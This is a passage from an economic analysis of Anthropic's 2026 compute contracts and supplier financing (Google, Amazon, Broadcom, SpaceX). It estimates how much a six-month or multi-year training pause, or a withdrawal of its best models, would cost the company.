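Individual contracts have changed too. The Microsoft deal was for $30 billion of cloud capacity when the companies announced it, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*, and the minimum is now $44.9 billion. The Google minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between two filings. These figures are therefore best read as a snapshot of November 2026.

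### What customers have promised in return

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises to it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than it earned in the second quarter. Anthropic has promised the three cloud companies about 26 times the value of that backlog.

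This mismatch helps Anthropic while its sales are growing quickly. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later it spent 55 percent of revenue on compute, because sales had grown faster than the capacity it had ordered in advance.

Revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, but compute costs rose 77 percent to $9.9 billion, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to the loss mentioned earlier. The company told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

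Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. If enough businesses accept, its income during a pause would be more secure.

### Six months without training

Suppose Anthropic had stopped training new models for six months from 1 October 2026 but kept selling its existing ones. The example starts on that date because Anthropic has published its cash balance for 30 September.

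The example assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level, apart from any customers who leave. It also assumes that compute bills are half the $70.7 billion due over the year and that other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $5.7 billion. Those other costs are total costs minus compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations with shares. Figures are in billions of dollars.

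| Revenue lost, on average over the six months | None | 20% | 50% | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 33.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Compute bills | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Other costs | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Cash used | 12.8 | 19.5 | 29.7 | 46.7 |
| Left from $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments | 119.1 | 112.4 | 102.2 | 85.2 |

Anthropic could pay its bills in every column, including the implausible one in which it has no customers. The bills might not fall evenly across the year, but even if two-thirds of them came due during the pause, the company would use less than half its cash in the worst case. It also had $14.8 billion in undrawn credit.

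In November, Anthropic sold shares. It reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together with the September balance, that makes about $249.5 billion. Google and Microsoft were among the seven companies, so some of the money Anthropic would rely on during a pause came from companies it would be paying.

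The pause would still be expensive compared with carrying on. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the four quarters after September at $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third-quarter rate. The first six months would bring in $61.4 billion at the faster rate and at most about $41 billion at the slower one. If Anthropic kept every customer but its sales stopped growing, it would forgo between about $7 billion and $28 billion of revenue over those six months. That lost revenue counts toward V in the test for keeping a promise, along with any profits lost after the pause because Anthropic's next model arrived late.

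This may overstate the damage. Anthropic's existing models would not get worse, and sales could keep growing for a while as businesses found new uses for them. But a fall in sales might last well beyond the six months if customers rebuilt their software around a rival's model.

As creditors, the three cloud companies would have little reason to object to a short pause, because Anthropic would still owe them their minimum payments. Each also has its own AI models to offer dissatisfied Claude users. Some of those users are already customers of the cloud companies, whose marketplaces bring in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue. However, the companies would lose the fees they earn on Claude sales, and their Anthropic shares might fall in value.

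### A pause that goes on for years

Anthropic depends much more on growth to make the later payments. After the $70.7 billion, it must pay another $380.9 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is only $68 billion.

If revenue never grew again and other costs stayed flat, Anthropic would spend about $25 billion more than it earned in the first year and about $72 billion more in each later year. Its $249.5 billion would run out around the end of 2030. If revenue settled a fifth lower, the money would last until early 2030. These rough estimates may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic could probably drop some of the conditional deals and cut its other spending.

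Those dates are still surprisingly distant for a company often described as needing to grow at all costs. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak. Sales would probably also fall short during a pause, so the same caution would help. But Anthropic has since made several of its largest commitments, and a pause would be harder to afford if demand were already weak.

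Investors might not wait until 2030. A company that burned $72 billion a year with no prospect of growth would find it hard to sell more shares, and its leaders would see the trouble coming long before the cash ran out. A lab that plans to pause until it has solved a difficult safety problem, however long that takes, faces a much greater financial risk than one that plans to stop for six months.

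### Taking the best models off sale

Now suppose Anthropic continues training but withdraws its best models for the same six months. The result depends on how much revenue those models bring in and how many of their users would accept an older model. The shares below are assumptions, and the other inputs are the same as before. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Share of revenue from the withdrawn models | Revenue if half of that spending moves to Anthropic's older models | Cash used | Revenue if none of it does | Cash used |
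|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 27.1 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 26.3 |
| 60% | 23.7 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 33.1 |
| 80% | 20.3 | 26.3 | 6.8 | 39.9 |

Anthropic could also afford to withdraw models, but it would probably lose more than in a pause of the same length, mainly because a pause drives customers away gradually. If customers left at a steady rate over a six-month pause until 40 percent of revenue was gone, the average loss would be 20 percent, or $6.8 billion. Withdrawing models that earn 40 percent of revenue would cost the full 40 percent from the first day, or $13.6 billion over six months, if no customers accepted a substitute.

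Some customers would also find it harder to forgive Anthropic for withdrawing a model than for falling behind a rival. A business that has built a product on a model can plan for a rival's model overtaking it, but has to act at once if the model disappears. Customers who agreed to minimum payments might argue that they no longer owed the money, since Anthropic had stopped supplying what they signed up for.

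A withdrawal also frees a different set of chips. If the withdrawn models used 60 percent of the compute that serves customers, Anthropic could give its researchers that share, which would be about a fifth more compute than they had in the first half of 2026. A lab that withdrew a dangerous model but kept training might therefore build its next model sooner, which may be desirable if that model is a safer replacement.

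Over a longer period, pausing training could become more expensive than withdrawing a model from sale. A lab can end a withdrawal as soon as it has fixed the fault or has something better to sell, but a lab that stops training falls further behind each month and will still be behind when it resumes.

### Could customers use the training chips?

During a pause, Anthropic could use its research chips to serve customers. The company says in its filing that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

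Estimates differ on how much capacity the switch would free. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. But *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) put the entire compute bill for the same period at $8.9 billion, with less than a third of it going to customers. Zinner's figure of 55 percent of revenue also comes to about $9 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes research costs other than compute. If the $2.4 billion is all compute, about $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion is left for research.

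With that split, moving all research compute to customers would give them 3.7 times as much as before, or five times as much with Kahn's figures. The table uses the smaller research figure and assumes that compute needs grow in line with usage.

| Change in customers' usage over six months | Share of the freed research compute they would absorb |
|---|---:|
| Falls by 20% | None, and some of the chips already serving customers fall idle |
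| Stays the same | None |
| Grows 10% a quarter | 8% |
| Grows 47% a quarter, as revenue did in the third quarter | 43% |
| Grows to 3.7 times its starting level | All of it |

Growth as fast as in the last row is possible. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6 times its revenue in the first. But the company was releasing better models throughout that period, which it would not do during a pause. Even at the third-quarter growth rate, which would be high for a lab releasing no new models, customers would use less than half of the freed compute. More chips would also arrive during the pause.

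Anthropic ran short of compute that summer. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. If the first-half split still held, serving customers took only about $2.7 billion of compute in the whole quarter, so much of the shortage must have come from Anthropic's own research rather than from customers waiting to be served. A pause would end that part of the shortage without bringing in any new customers.

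The freed chips would be more useful for replacing that short-term capacity, which is a surer gain than new sales. Anthropic already plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity, and a pause would let it do so earlier. This could save up to $5.0 billion a quarter once Anthropic can leave the short-term contracts, though SpaceX's can't end before spring 2027.

Anthropic could also cut its prices. In the first half of 2026 it spent only about 15 cents on serving compute for each dollar of revenue, and during a pause the extra chips would already be paid for. If it halved its prices, usage would have to double to keep revenue level, which would take up a little over a third of the freed compute. Rivals could cut their prices too, leaving everyone with less income and Anthropic with no more customers than before.

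### Why capacity already paid for gets used

Paying for capacity in advance can commit a firm to using it. The economist Michael Spence argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977) that an established firm might build more capacity than it needs in order to discourage newcomers. If a newcomer entered the market, the firm could quickly raise output and drive down the price.

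In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit asked whether the firm would do this once the newcomer had arrived. He concluded that it would use its capacity only in ways that were profitable at that point, so it had no reason to build plant that would stand idle. But capacity still changes what is profitable. If each unit of output requires *w* in running costs and *r* in capacity costs, a firm that hasn't yet bought its capacity weighs *w* + *r* before making another unit, while one that has already paid for it weighs only *w*.

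For instance, suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make (*w*) and 30 for the capacity (*r*). If both buy capacity as they need it, each makes 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If one firm instead pays for 30 units of capacity beforehand, it makes all 30, because each unit then costs only 10 to make. The other firm anticipates this and makes only 15. The first firm's profit rises to 450 after paying for the capacity, and the second firm's falls to 225.

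Anthropic's minimum payments could have a similar effect on training. For example, a training run might need $10 billion of compute and $1 billion of other spending, and produce a model worth $8 billion to the lab. A lab that rents compute for each run would turn it down, because it would spend $11 billion to gain $8 billion. But a lab that owes the $10 billion whether or not it trains the model would go ahead, because the run adds only $1 billion to its spending.

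Unlike Dixit's firm, which has only one use for its capacity, a lab has several. If customers would pay $7.5 billion to use the same chips, the training run costs $8.5 billion once the lost revenue is counted, and the lab earns more by serving customers. Prepaid compute therefore gives a lab a reason to train only when customers don't want the compute and the lab can't return it or rent it to someone else.

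That seems likely for much of Anthropic's compute during a pause. Unless usage grew extraordinarily fast, customers wouldn't need most of the research chips, and training on them would cost little beyond salaries Anthropic would be paying anyway. The temptation to train would grow as suppliers delivered new chips and billed Anthropic for them.

The first-half split gives a rough estimate of how much the contracts add to the cost of pausing. If Anthropic could hand back its research compute for six months and stop paying for it, it would save about $26 billion of the $35.4 billion in bills. Even if it lost a fifth of its revenue, it would end the six months with about $19 billion more than if it had kept training and its sales had not changed. If it can't cancel the contracts, the same pause would leave it with $6.8 billion less than if it had kept training.

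In practice the difference would be smaller, because Anthropic could return some of the short-term capacity and would earn money from some of the freed chips. Compute that a lab could return at will would also cost more, and suppliers might not have built as much of it. Still, the saving lost to the minimum payments is probably larger than the revenue Anthropic would lose in most versions of a six-month pause. That makes it the strongest evidence so far that ties to suppliers weaken a lab's reasons to stop, even when the lab has plenty of cash.

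In Dixit's model, the second firm cuts its output because it can see that the first has paid for its capacity. A rival lab that sees Anthropic's contracts and expects it to keep training could instead buy more compute to avoid falling behind. It would then have prepaid chips too, and would find it harder to join a pause if Anthropic ever proposed one.

Anthropic could reduce the temptation to resume training by committing the chips freed by a pause to something else. It could give them to safety researchers, although the researchers could hand them back to the training teams at any time. If it instead sold customers multi-year contracts to use the chips, it would have to find others before it could train at full scale again. That would give outsiders more reason to believe in the pause, but Anthropic would need to find the customers and probably offer them a steep discount.

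Outsiders would also need a way to check. Strauss and O'Reilly pointed out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, or how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) it handles for customers. They want regulators to require such figures so that investors can judge whether the compute is earning a return. If Anthropic announced a pause, investors could also use the figures to see whether its work for customers grew enough to account for the chips it had freed.

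## Investment in Anthropic that depends on chips delivered and revenue earned

Some of the companies that sell Anthropic compute have agreed to provide more money if it meets certain conditions. Google has offered up to $20 billion and Amazon up to $15 billion, and Broadcom will let Anthropic postpone up to $42 billion of chip rent. Only Google's money is known to depend on revenue. A pause would cost Anthropic more if it made the company miss these conditions.

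In the copies filed with its prospectus, Anthropic blacked out the revenue and capacity targets, the chip prices, and some of the prices at which debt turns into shares. Rijo explained that US rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

### Google's revenue targets

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting preferred stock under an agreement signed in March 2026. Until December 2030, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more, according to Zinner. To get it, Anthropic must meet conditions in certain compute contracts with third parties and reach targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Rijo put Google's funding at $30 billion, which seems to include the $10 billion already paid. A pause could therefore put at most $20 billion of Google's funding at risk.

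The $20 billion may already be smaller. It falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and Google was one of the companies that bought shares privately in November.

A pause would be slow to affect whether Anthropic meets a target based on 12 months of revenue. The table shows a hypothetical case in which Anthropic stops training on 1 October 2026 and doesn't resume for a year. It starts from revenue of about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

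| Revenue over the previous 12 months, as of the end of | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No pause, with growth at the third-quarter rate | 58 | 90 | 132 | 194 |
| Pause, with sales flat | 50 | 63 | 68 | 68 |
| Pause, with sales a fifth lower from the start | 47 | 56 | 58 | 54 |

Even with flat sales, the 12-month total would rise by about a third between December and June, because recent strong quarters would replace weaker ones from early 2026. If Google's target were $60 billion, Anthropic would reach it by March with flat sales, but wouldn't reach it with sales a fifth lower. Anthropic wouldn't reach a target of $100 billion in either case, although it would have passed it by June if sales had kept growing.

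Anthropic told investors that it had always exceeded its targets. That is little evidence of whether it would meet them during a pause, since its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start and autumn of 2026.

Google can also defer the funding tied to revenue, so Anthropic may have to wait for the money even after reaching a target. Google sells its own models, so it might not mind delaying a competitor.

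However, Anthropic chooses when to ask for Google's money. It could ask before it announced a pause, or wait until it had resumed training and its sales had recovered. If it waited, a pause of a few months would probably only delay the money. Anthropic had not drawn any of it by the end of June.

### Amazon's capacity milestones

In April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same preferred stock and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion installments. Anthropic receives each installment when it reaches a milestone for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. The total is up to about $20 billion, although The Next Web reported up to $25 billion when the companies announced the deal. The lower figure is safer to use because Zinner took it from the prospectus.

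A pause in training wouldn't necessarily stop this money. Anthropic has agreed with Amazon on up to five gigawatts of new capacity, according to a funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. During a pause, Anthropic could keep taking delivery of that capacity and use it to serve customers. But if a milestone required more capacity than its minimum payments already oblige it to buy, Anthropic would have to order chips it didn't need or go without the next $5 billion.

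The milestones could also make a pause harder to sustain. They reward Anthropic for taking on more compute, which adds to the temptation to train on idle chips.

Amazon's agreements cap its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent, and Google's cap is 14.99 percent. But each investor can waive its own cap, so Anthropic can't rely on the caps to keep its suppliers' stakes small. Any money that a cap keeps from converting into shares remains an interest-free loan. Amazon already holds $6.2 billion of older loans that didn't convert because of its cap.

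An interest-free loan of $5 billion would save Anthropic $450 million a year compared with borrowing at the 9 percent that Broadcom charges. Instead of interest, Amazon gets the chance to turn the loan into shares that could be valuable later.

### Paying chip rent with notes

Broadcom's arrangement works differently. It doesn't give Anthropic any cash, but lets it pay rent with a form of debt called notes.

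1. Anthropic leases computing capacity that uses TPUs, the AI chips Google developed with Broadcom. It has committed $125.2 billion over five years, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic (2026) expects this generation of chips to start coming online in 2027.
2. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter.
3. Anthropic can cover fees by issuing notes to Broadcom instead of paying cash, up to a total of $42 billion.
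4. Each quarter, the interest on the notes is added to the debt.
5. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares. Otherwise Anthropic has to repay them with the accumulated interest.

The notes could cover about a third of the rent. If the lease costs the same every quarter, the fee is about $6.3 billion. If Anthropic could pay the whole fee in notes, it could go about 20 months without paying this rent in cash. The notes could help Anthropic through a pause, as long as it remained entitled to use them, but they would help little before the chips arrive in 2027.

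Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9 percent annual interest. Notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13 percent. Since interest is added every quarter, $10 billion of notes grows over three years to

**$10 billion × (1 + r/4)¹²**

where *r* is the annual rate. In billions of dollars:

| Interest rate | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
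| 9% | 10.93 | 11.95 | 13.06 |
| 13% | 11.36 | 12.92 | 14.68 |

The higher rate adds $1.62 billion to the debt after three years. Because the rate depends on when Anthropic issues a note, notes issued before a breach would apparently stay at 9 percent. If Anthropic paid two full quarters of rent with 13 percent notes, it would owe about $2 billion more after three years than it would at 9 percent. If the pause had caused the breach, this extra debt would count toward K in the test for keeping a promise. It is much less than the $7 billion to $28 billion of revenue Anthropic might forgo in a six-month pause.

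### What could put Anthropic in breach

It is unclear exactly what starts a Breach Period. Anthropic warned investors about the consequences of payment and performance defaults. A lab that paused but kept paying its rent would not be in payment default. A performance default usually means failing to do something the contract requires, so slow growth alone wouldn't ordinarily count.

But lenders often add financial conditions, such as a minimum cash balance. If Broadcom has done so, a long pause could start a Breach Period even if Anthropic paid every bill on time.

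In April, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of the new capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success," as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. This is more likely a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that demand might fall short than a requirement that Anthropic keep growing.

A default could hurt Anthropic much more than a higher interest rate would. According to KSL, certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to pay them with the notes. If half of the $125.2 billion came due at once, Anthropic would need $62.6 billion, about a quarter of the $249.5 billion it had after its November share sales.

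Anthropic could pay that sum early in a pause, though it would also have enough cash then to avoid a payment default in the first place. But if revenue never grew again, Anthropic would have only about $80 billion left by late 2029, on the estimate given earlier. A missed payment at that point could lead to a demand for tens of billions of dollars that it could not meet.

Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026, and may have to add more in some circumstances. If those circumstances include weaker finances, a long pause could tie up more cash when Anthropic is running short.

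Broadcom may not be the only company that decides how to respond if Anthropic pays its rent late. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's hardware and lease it to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A chip maker might forgive a late payment to keep a customer, but the financiers have less reason to be patient because they sell no chips. Broadcom's promise to support part of the financing may reassure them.

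### Influence without votes

The known rights of Google, Amazon and Broadcom mostly concern money. The reported terms don't give any of them a right to approve Anthropic's training plans or overrule a decision to pause.

| Supplier | What makes the money available | Likely effect of a pause | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Revenue over the previous 12 months, and conditions in other compute contracts | Little at first, but missed targets become more likely over time | Defer funding tied to revenue |
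| Amazon | Capacity milestones | None if Anthropic keeps taking enough capacity | Recover older loans from money it owes Anthropic |
| Broadcom | Rent falling due | None while Anthropic avoids a breach | After certain defaults, demand much of the rent at once |

Amazon's right to recover its loans looks strong. When the older loans mature, Amazon can choose to deduct the $6.2 billion from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, without suing or waiting for Anthropic to pay.

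But Amazon would much rather have the shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that Anthropic valued these notes at $130.5 billion at the end of September because they can convert into so much stock. Their value would have to fall by about 95 percent before Amazon would do better by taking back its $6.2 billion.

Anthropic says the suppliers' nonvoting shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A supplier that disliked a pause could therefore sell its stake to investors who could vote against management, but the founders' special share would still outvote them. A large sale could also lower the value of employees' shares.

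Lenders have also had trouble getting information from Anthropic. Before the company published its accounts, investors considering $4.6 billion of its chip-lease debt told Semafor that they hadn't received detailed financial information. Broadcom was not backing that part of the debt, and some of the investors turned it down. Anthropic evidently had enough bargaining power to withhold information that lenders normally expect. Now that it is listed, its suppliers can at least see its quarterly results.

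Outsiders have a harder time following the suppliers' interests. The prospectus's sections on major shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors noted that they therefore omit Amazon and Google, even though the two companies have some of the largest financial relationships with Anthropic.

Even without votes, suppliers have strong financial reasons to care about a pause. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion. If a pause reduced that value by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over two years.

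Broadcom depends more on Anthropic's spending than Amazon does. The yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to Broadcom is about 39 percent of Broadcom's revenue, compared with 1.5 percent for Amazon. Broadcom would therefore want Anthropic to keep buying chips.

Suppliers can act on these interests without breaking a contract. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest, and that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect Anthropic's access to compute. A supplier unhappy with a pause might offer Anthropic worse terms on its next order, a risk that any lab planning to resume training would have to take seriously.

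Anthropic has some protection because it can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier treated it badly, it could place its next order with another. This option would help less if all the suppliers were short of chips, or if they all disliked the pause.

### Could Anthropic do without the money?

Anthropic has enough cash to give up the money from Google and Amazon during a short pause. The $35 billion they have offered is about 14 percent of the cash Anthropic had after its November share sales. The earlier estimates of how long its cash would last didn't include this funding, so losing it would not shorten them.

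K includes only how much better Google's and Amazon's terms are than what other investors would offer. If Amazon pays the market price for its shares, that advantage may be close to zero.

Terms agreed in advance could be worth more. Suppose Amazon had agreed to invest $5 billion at $80 a share, and a pause pushed the market price down to $60. Amazon would pay $5 billion for 62.5 million shares worth $3.75 billion, a gain of $1.25 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic would lose that benefit if the pause also caused it to miss the milestone. The blacked-out prices could therefore affect K considerably.

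The funding matters more in a pause that lasts for years. We estimated earlier that Anthropic would fall short by about $72 billion a year if its revenue stayed flat. At that rate, $35 billion would cover roughly six months, and Broadcom's notes could postpone enough rent to cover another seven months. That might matter a great deal if other investors had stopped buying Anthropic's shares.

Google's money would be the hardest to get after a pause lasting years, because Anthropic would probably have missed its revenue targets. Anthropic could reduce this risk by drawing the money before it paused, but it might then issue shares it didn't need to. It could also ask Google to freeze the targets during any pause for safety. Google would then take more of the financial risk, but Anthropic would have one less reason to cut the pause short.

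## SpaceX's rental of computing capacity to Anthropic, its competitor

SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. Three months later it began renting chips to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. In the prospectus for its share offering, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, for capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II data centres. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Payments over the full term would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

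If Anthropic had given notice on the day it paused, it would have owed three more months of rent, or about $3.75 billion, a twelfth of the full amount. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences," so Anthropic would apparently have forfeited nothing else. None of Anthropic's other large contracts is known to make pausing cost so little. Its cloud contracts, for instance, let it cancel only when the supplier is at fault.

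### How the terms changed

The two companies have since enlarged the contract and delayed when either can leave it. On 1 June, SpaceX amended its prospectus to add that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026). Anthropic's October filing contained bigger changes, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with the earlier terms.

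| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly rent at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Rent owed during the notice period | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |

In early December 2026, Anthropic can't yet give notice. If it had paused on 1 December and given notice as soon as each agreement allowed, it would have owed between about $12 billion and $22 billion. The range is wide because Anthropic hasn't published how the rent divides between the two agreements or the exact dates the fixed periods end. From April 2027, the cost of leaving falls to $9.3 billion, compared with at least $81 billion if both agreements run until May 2029 or later.

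At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year under a contract it can leave. That is more than its combined minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which average about $34 billion a year under contracts it can't leave.

### How much a pause would save

The exit right saves money only if the pause lasts longer than the notice period. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars if Anthropic pauses on 1 April 2027.

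| Length of pause | Rent if Anthropic keeps the capacity | Rent if it gives notice on the first day | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 6 months | 18.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 12 months | 37.2 | 9.3 | 27.9 |

The saving reduces V, the profit a lab loses by pausing. But Anthropic would have no right to get the chips back afterwards, so if it needed them to resume training, it might have to pay more for them or wait.

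Anthropic would also have to move some of its customers. It planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*), so stopping training wouldn't by itself empty those data centres. Anthropic would have to serve the subscribers on research chips it rents elsewhere. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for PitchBook, estimated in June that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Part of that was for duplicate capacity, which a lab with idle research chips wouldn't need to buy. However, the contract has more than doubled since then.

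Anthropic may stop renting from SpaceX even if it never pauses. In November its executives reportedly told financial analysts that the contracts would not continue past mid-2027, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回* (2026), a Chinese news report. Cape Fear Advisors had also reasoned that Anthropic would drop this supply contract first, because its monthly cost is high and longer-term capacity is cheaper.

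If Anthropic was going to stop renting from SpaceX anyway, a pause would save it little or no rent. Replacing SpaceX's chips with capacity under long contracts would lower Anthropic's ordinary costs but make a later pause more expensive, because it would have less capacity that it could hand back.

### A landlord that also trains models

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and controls its shareholder votes, says SpaceX asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point." SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it signed the contract. The clause that would let Anthropic stop cheaply therefore exists partly so that SpaceX, a rival, can take back the capacity to speed up its own AI development.

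Losing this capacity could seriously harm Anthropic while it is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, and SpaceX received about $5.0 billion from a customer it did not name, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to a competitor.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could cancel the contract when chips are scarce and offer a new one at two or three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At the full rate, that would cost Anthropic another $3.1 billion to $6.2 billion a month. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap.

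SpaceX would have less power over Anthropic if the lab had already paused training, because Anthropic could refuse the higher price and move its customers' work to its idle research chips. SpaceX would regain that power when Anthropic wanted to resume training, especially if it had by then filled its other chips with customers' work.

SpaceX also has a lot to lose, since the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told regulators that other customers would easily take the capacity. But if demand for chips fell, it might offer Anthropic a lower rent to stay. A paused lab could then be offered cheap compute that it had meant to give up.

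### What Musk has said about taking the chips back

Both companies have described the contract's 90-day exit term in securities filings. In May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could also take the chips back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (post reproduced by Willison), but this condition may not be in the contract. The companies' press release did not mention it, Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract, and Fortune (2026) called the matter unclear. SpaceX did not file the agreements with its prospectus, which makes the question hard to settle.

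Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX won't need such a condition, because it can give notice for any reason. The condition would matter if it let SpaceX cut Anthropic off before then or with less notice.

In principle, a supplier could help enforce safety promises by withdrawing chips from a dangerous lab. But Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and SpaceX would gain if he ruled against Anthropic, its competitor. Williamson's warning about hostages applies here, because a party that profits from a breach has a reason to find one.

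Musk's other statements have been friendlier, though they are also only remarks. In late May he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed the chips, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In July he vowed not to sabotage Anthropic, as Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported. When news came in November that Anthropic might leave, he said SpaceX would gladly take all the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite.

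### Where the chips would go

Anthropic's full order might use around 1.1 gigawatts of power, but this is a rough estimate because neither company has published a figure. Colossus 1 has about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. At the same power per chip, the 325,000 chips in the June contract would need about 440 megawatts. The rent has since risen about two and a half times, which would bring the total to about 1.1 gigawatts if SpaceX charges the same price per unit of power.

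Musk expected SpaceX to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Google also rents capacity for $920 million a month, or about 0.3 gigawatts by the same method. After both rentals, SpaceX would have roughly 1.1 to 1.6 gigawatts left for its own models and any smaller tenants. If it took back Anthropic's share and did not rent it out again, that amount would grow by 70 to 100 percent.

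SpaceX might not use the returned chips for training, however. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money from renting compute to those two companies. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), citing a New York Times report, says Musk has told staff that SpaceX is falling behind in AI and that what matters most is how much each chip earns. SpaceX would therefore probably look for another tenant before using the chips itself.

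Some of the chips are also poorly suited to training Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Delays are a serious problem in a large training run because the chips must constantly exchange results. But SpaceX could still use Colossus 1 to serve Grok's users, which would free better chips for training, and it could use Anthropic's share of Colossus II for training directly.

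The next company to rent Anthropic's chips from SpaceX might be another frontier lab. Musk says Google wants more of SpaceX's compute, although Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If Google took over the chips, it could use them to train Gemini, and they would not go to training Grok.

### How much a lone pause would slow the field

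Suppose four labs each use 100 units of compute for training, and one of them pauses. If its chips stay idle or serve customers, the field's training compute falls 25 percent, from 400 units to 300. If the lab returns 40 units and a rival trains with them, the total falls only 15 percent, to 340.

Which lab gets the returned chips matters more than the total computing capacity. Suppose the paused lab was in the lead and its nearest rival would take nine months to catch up at its normal pace. If the chips let the rival work one and a half times as fast, it would catch up in six months, and pausing for longer would no longer hold back the frontier. If the chips went to a lab much further behind, they might not affect the frontier at all during the pause.

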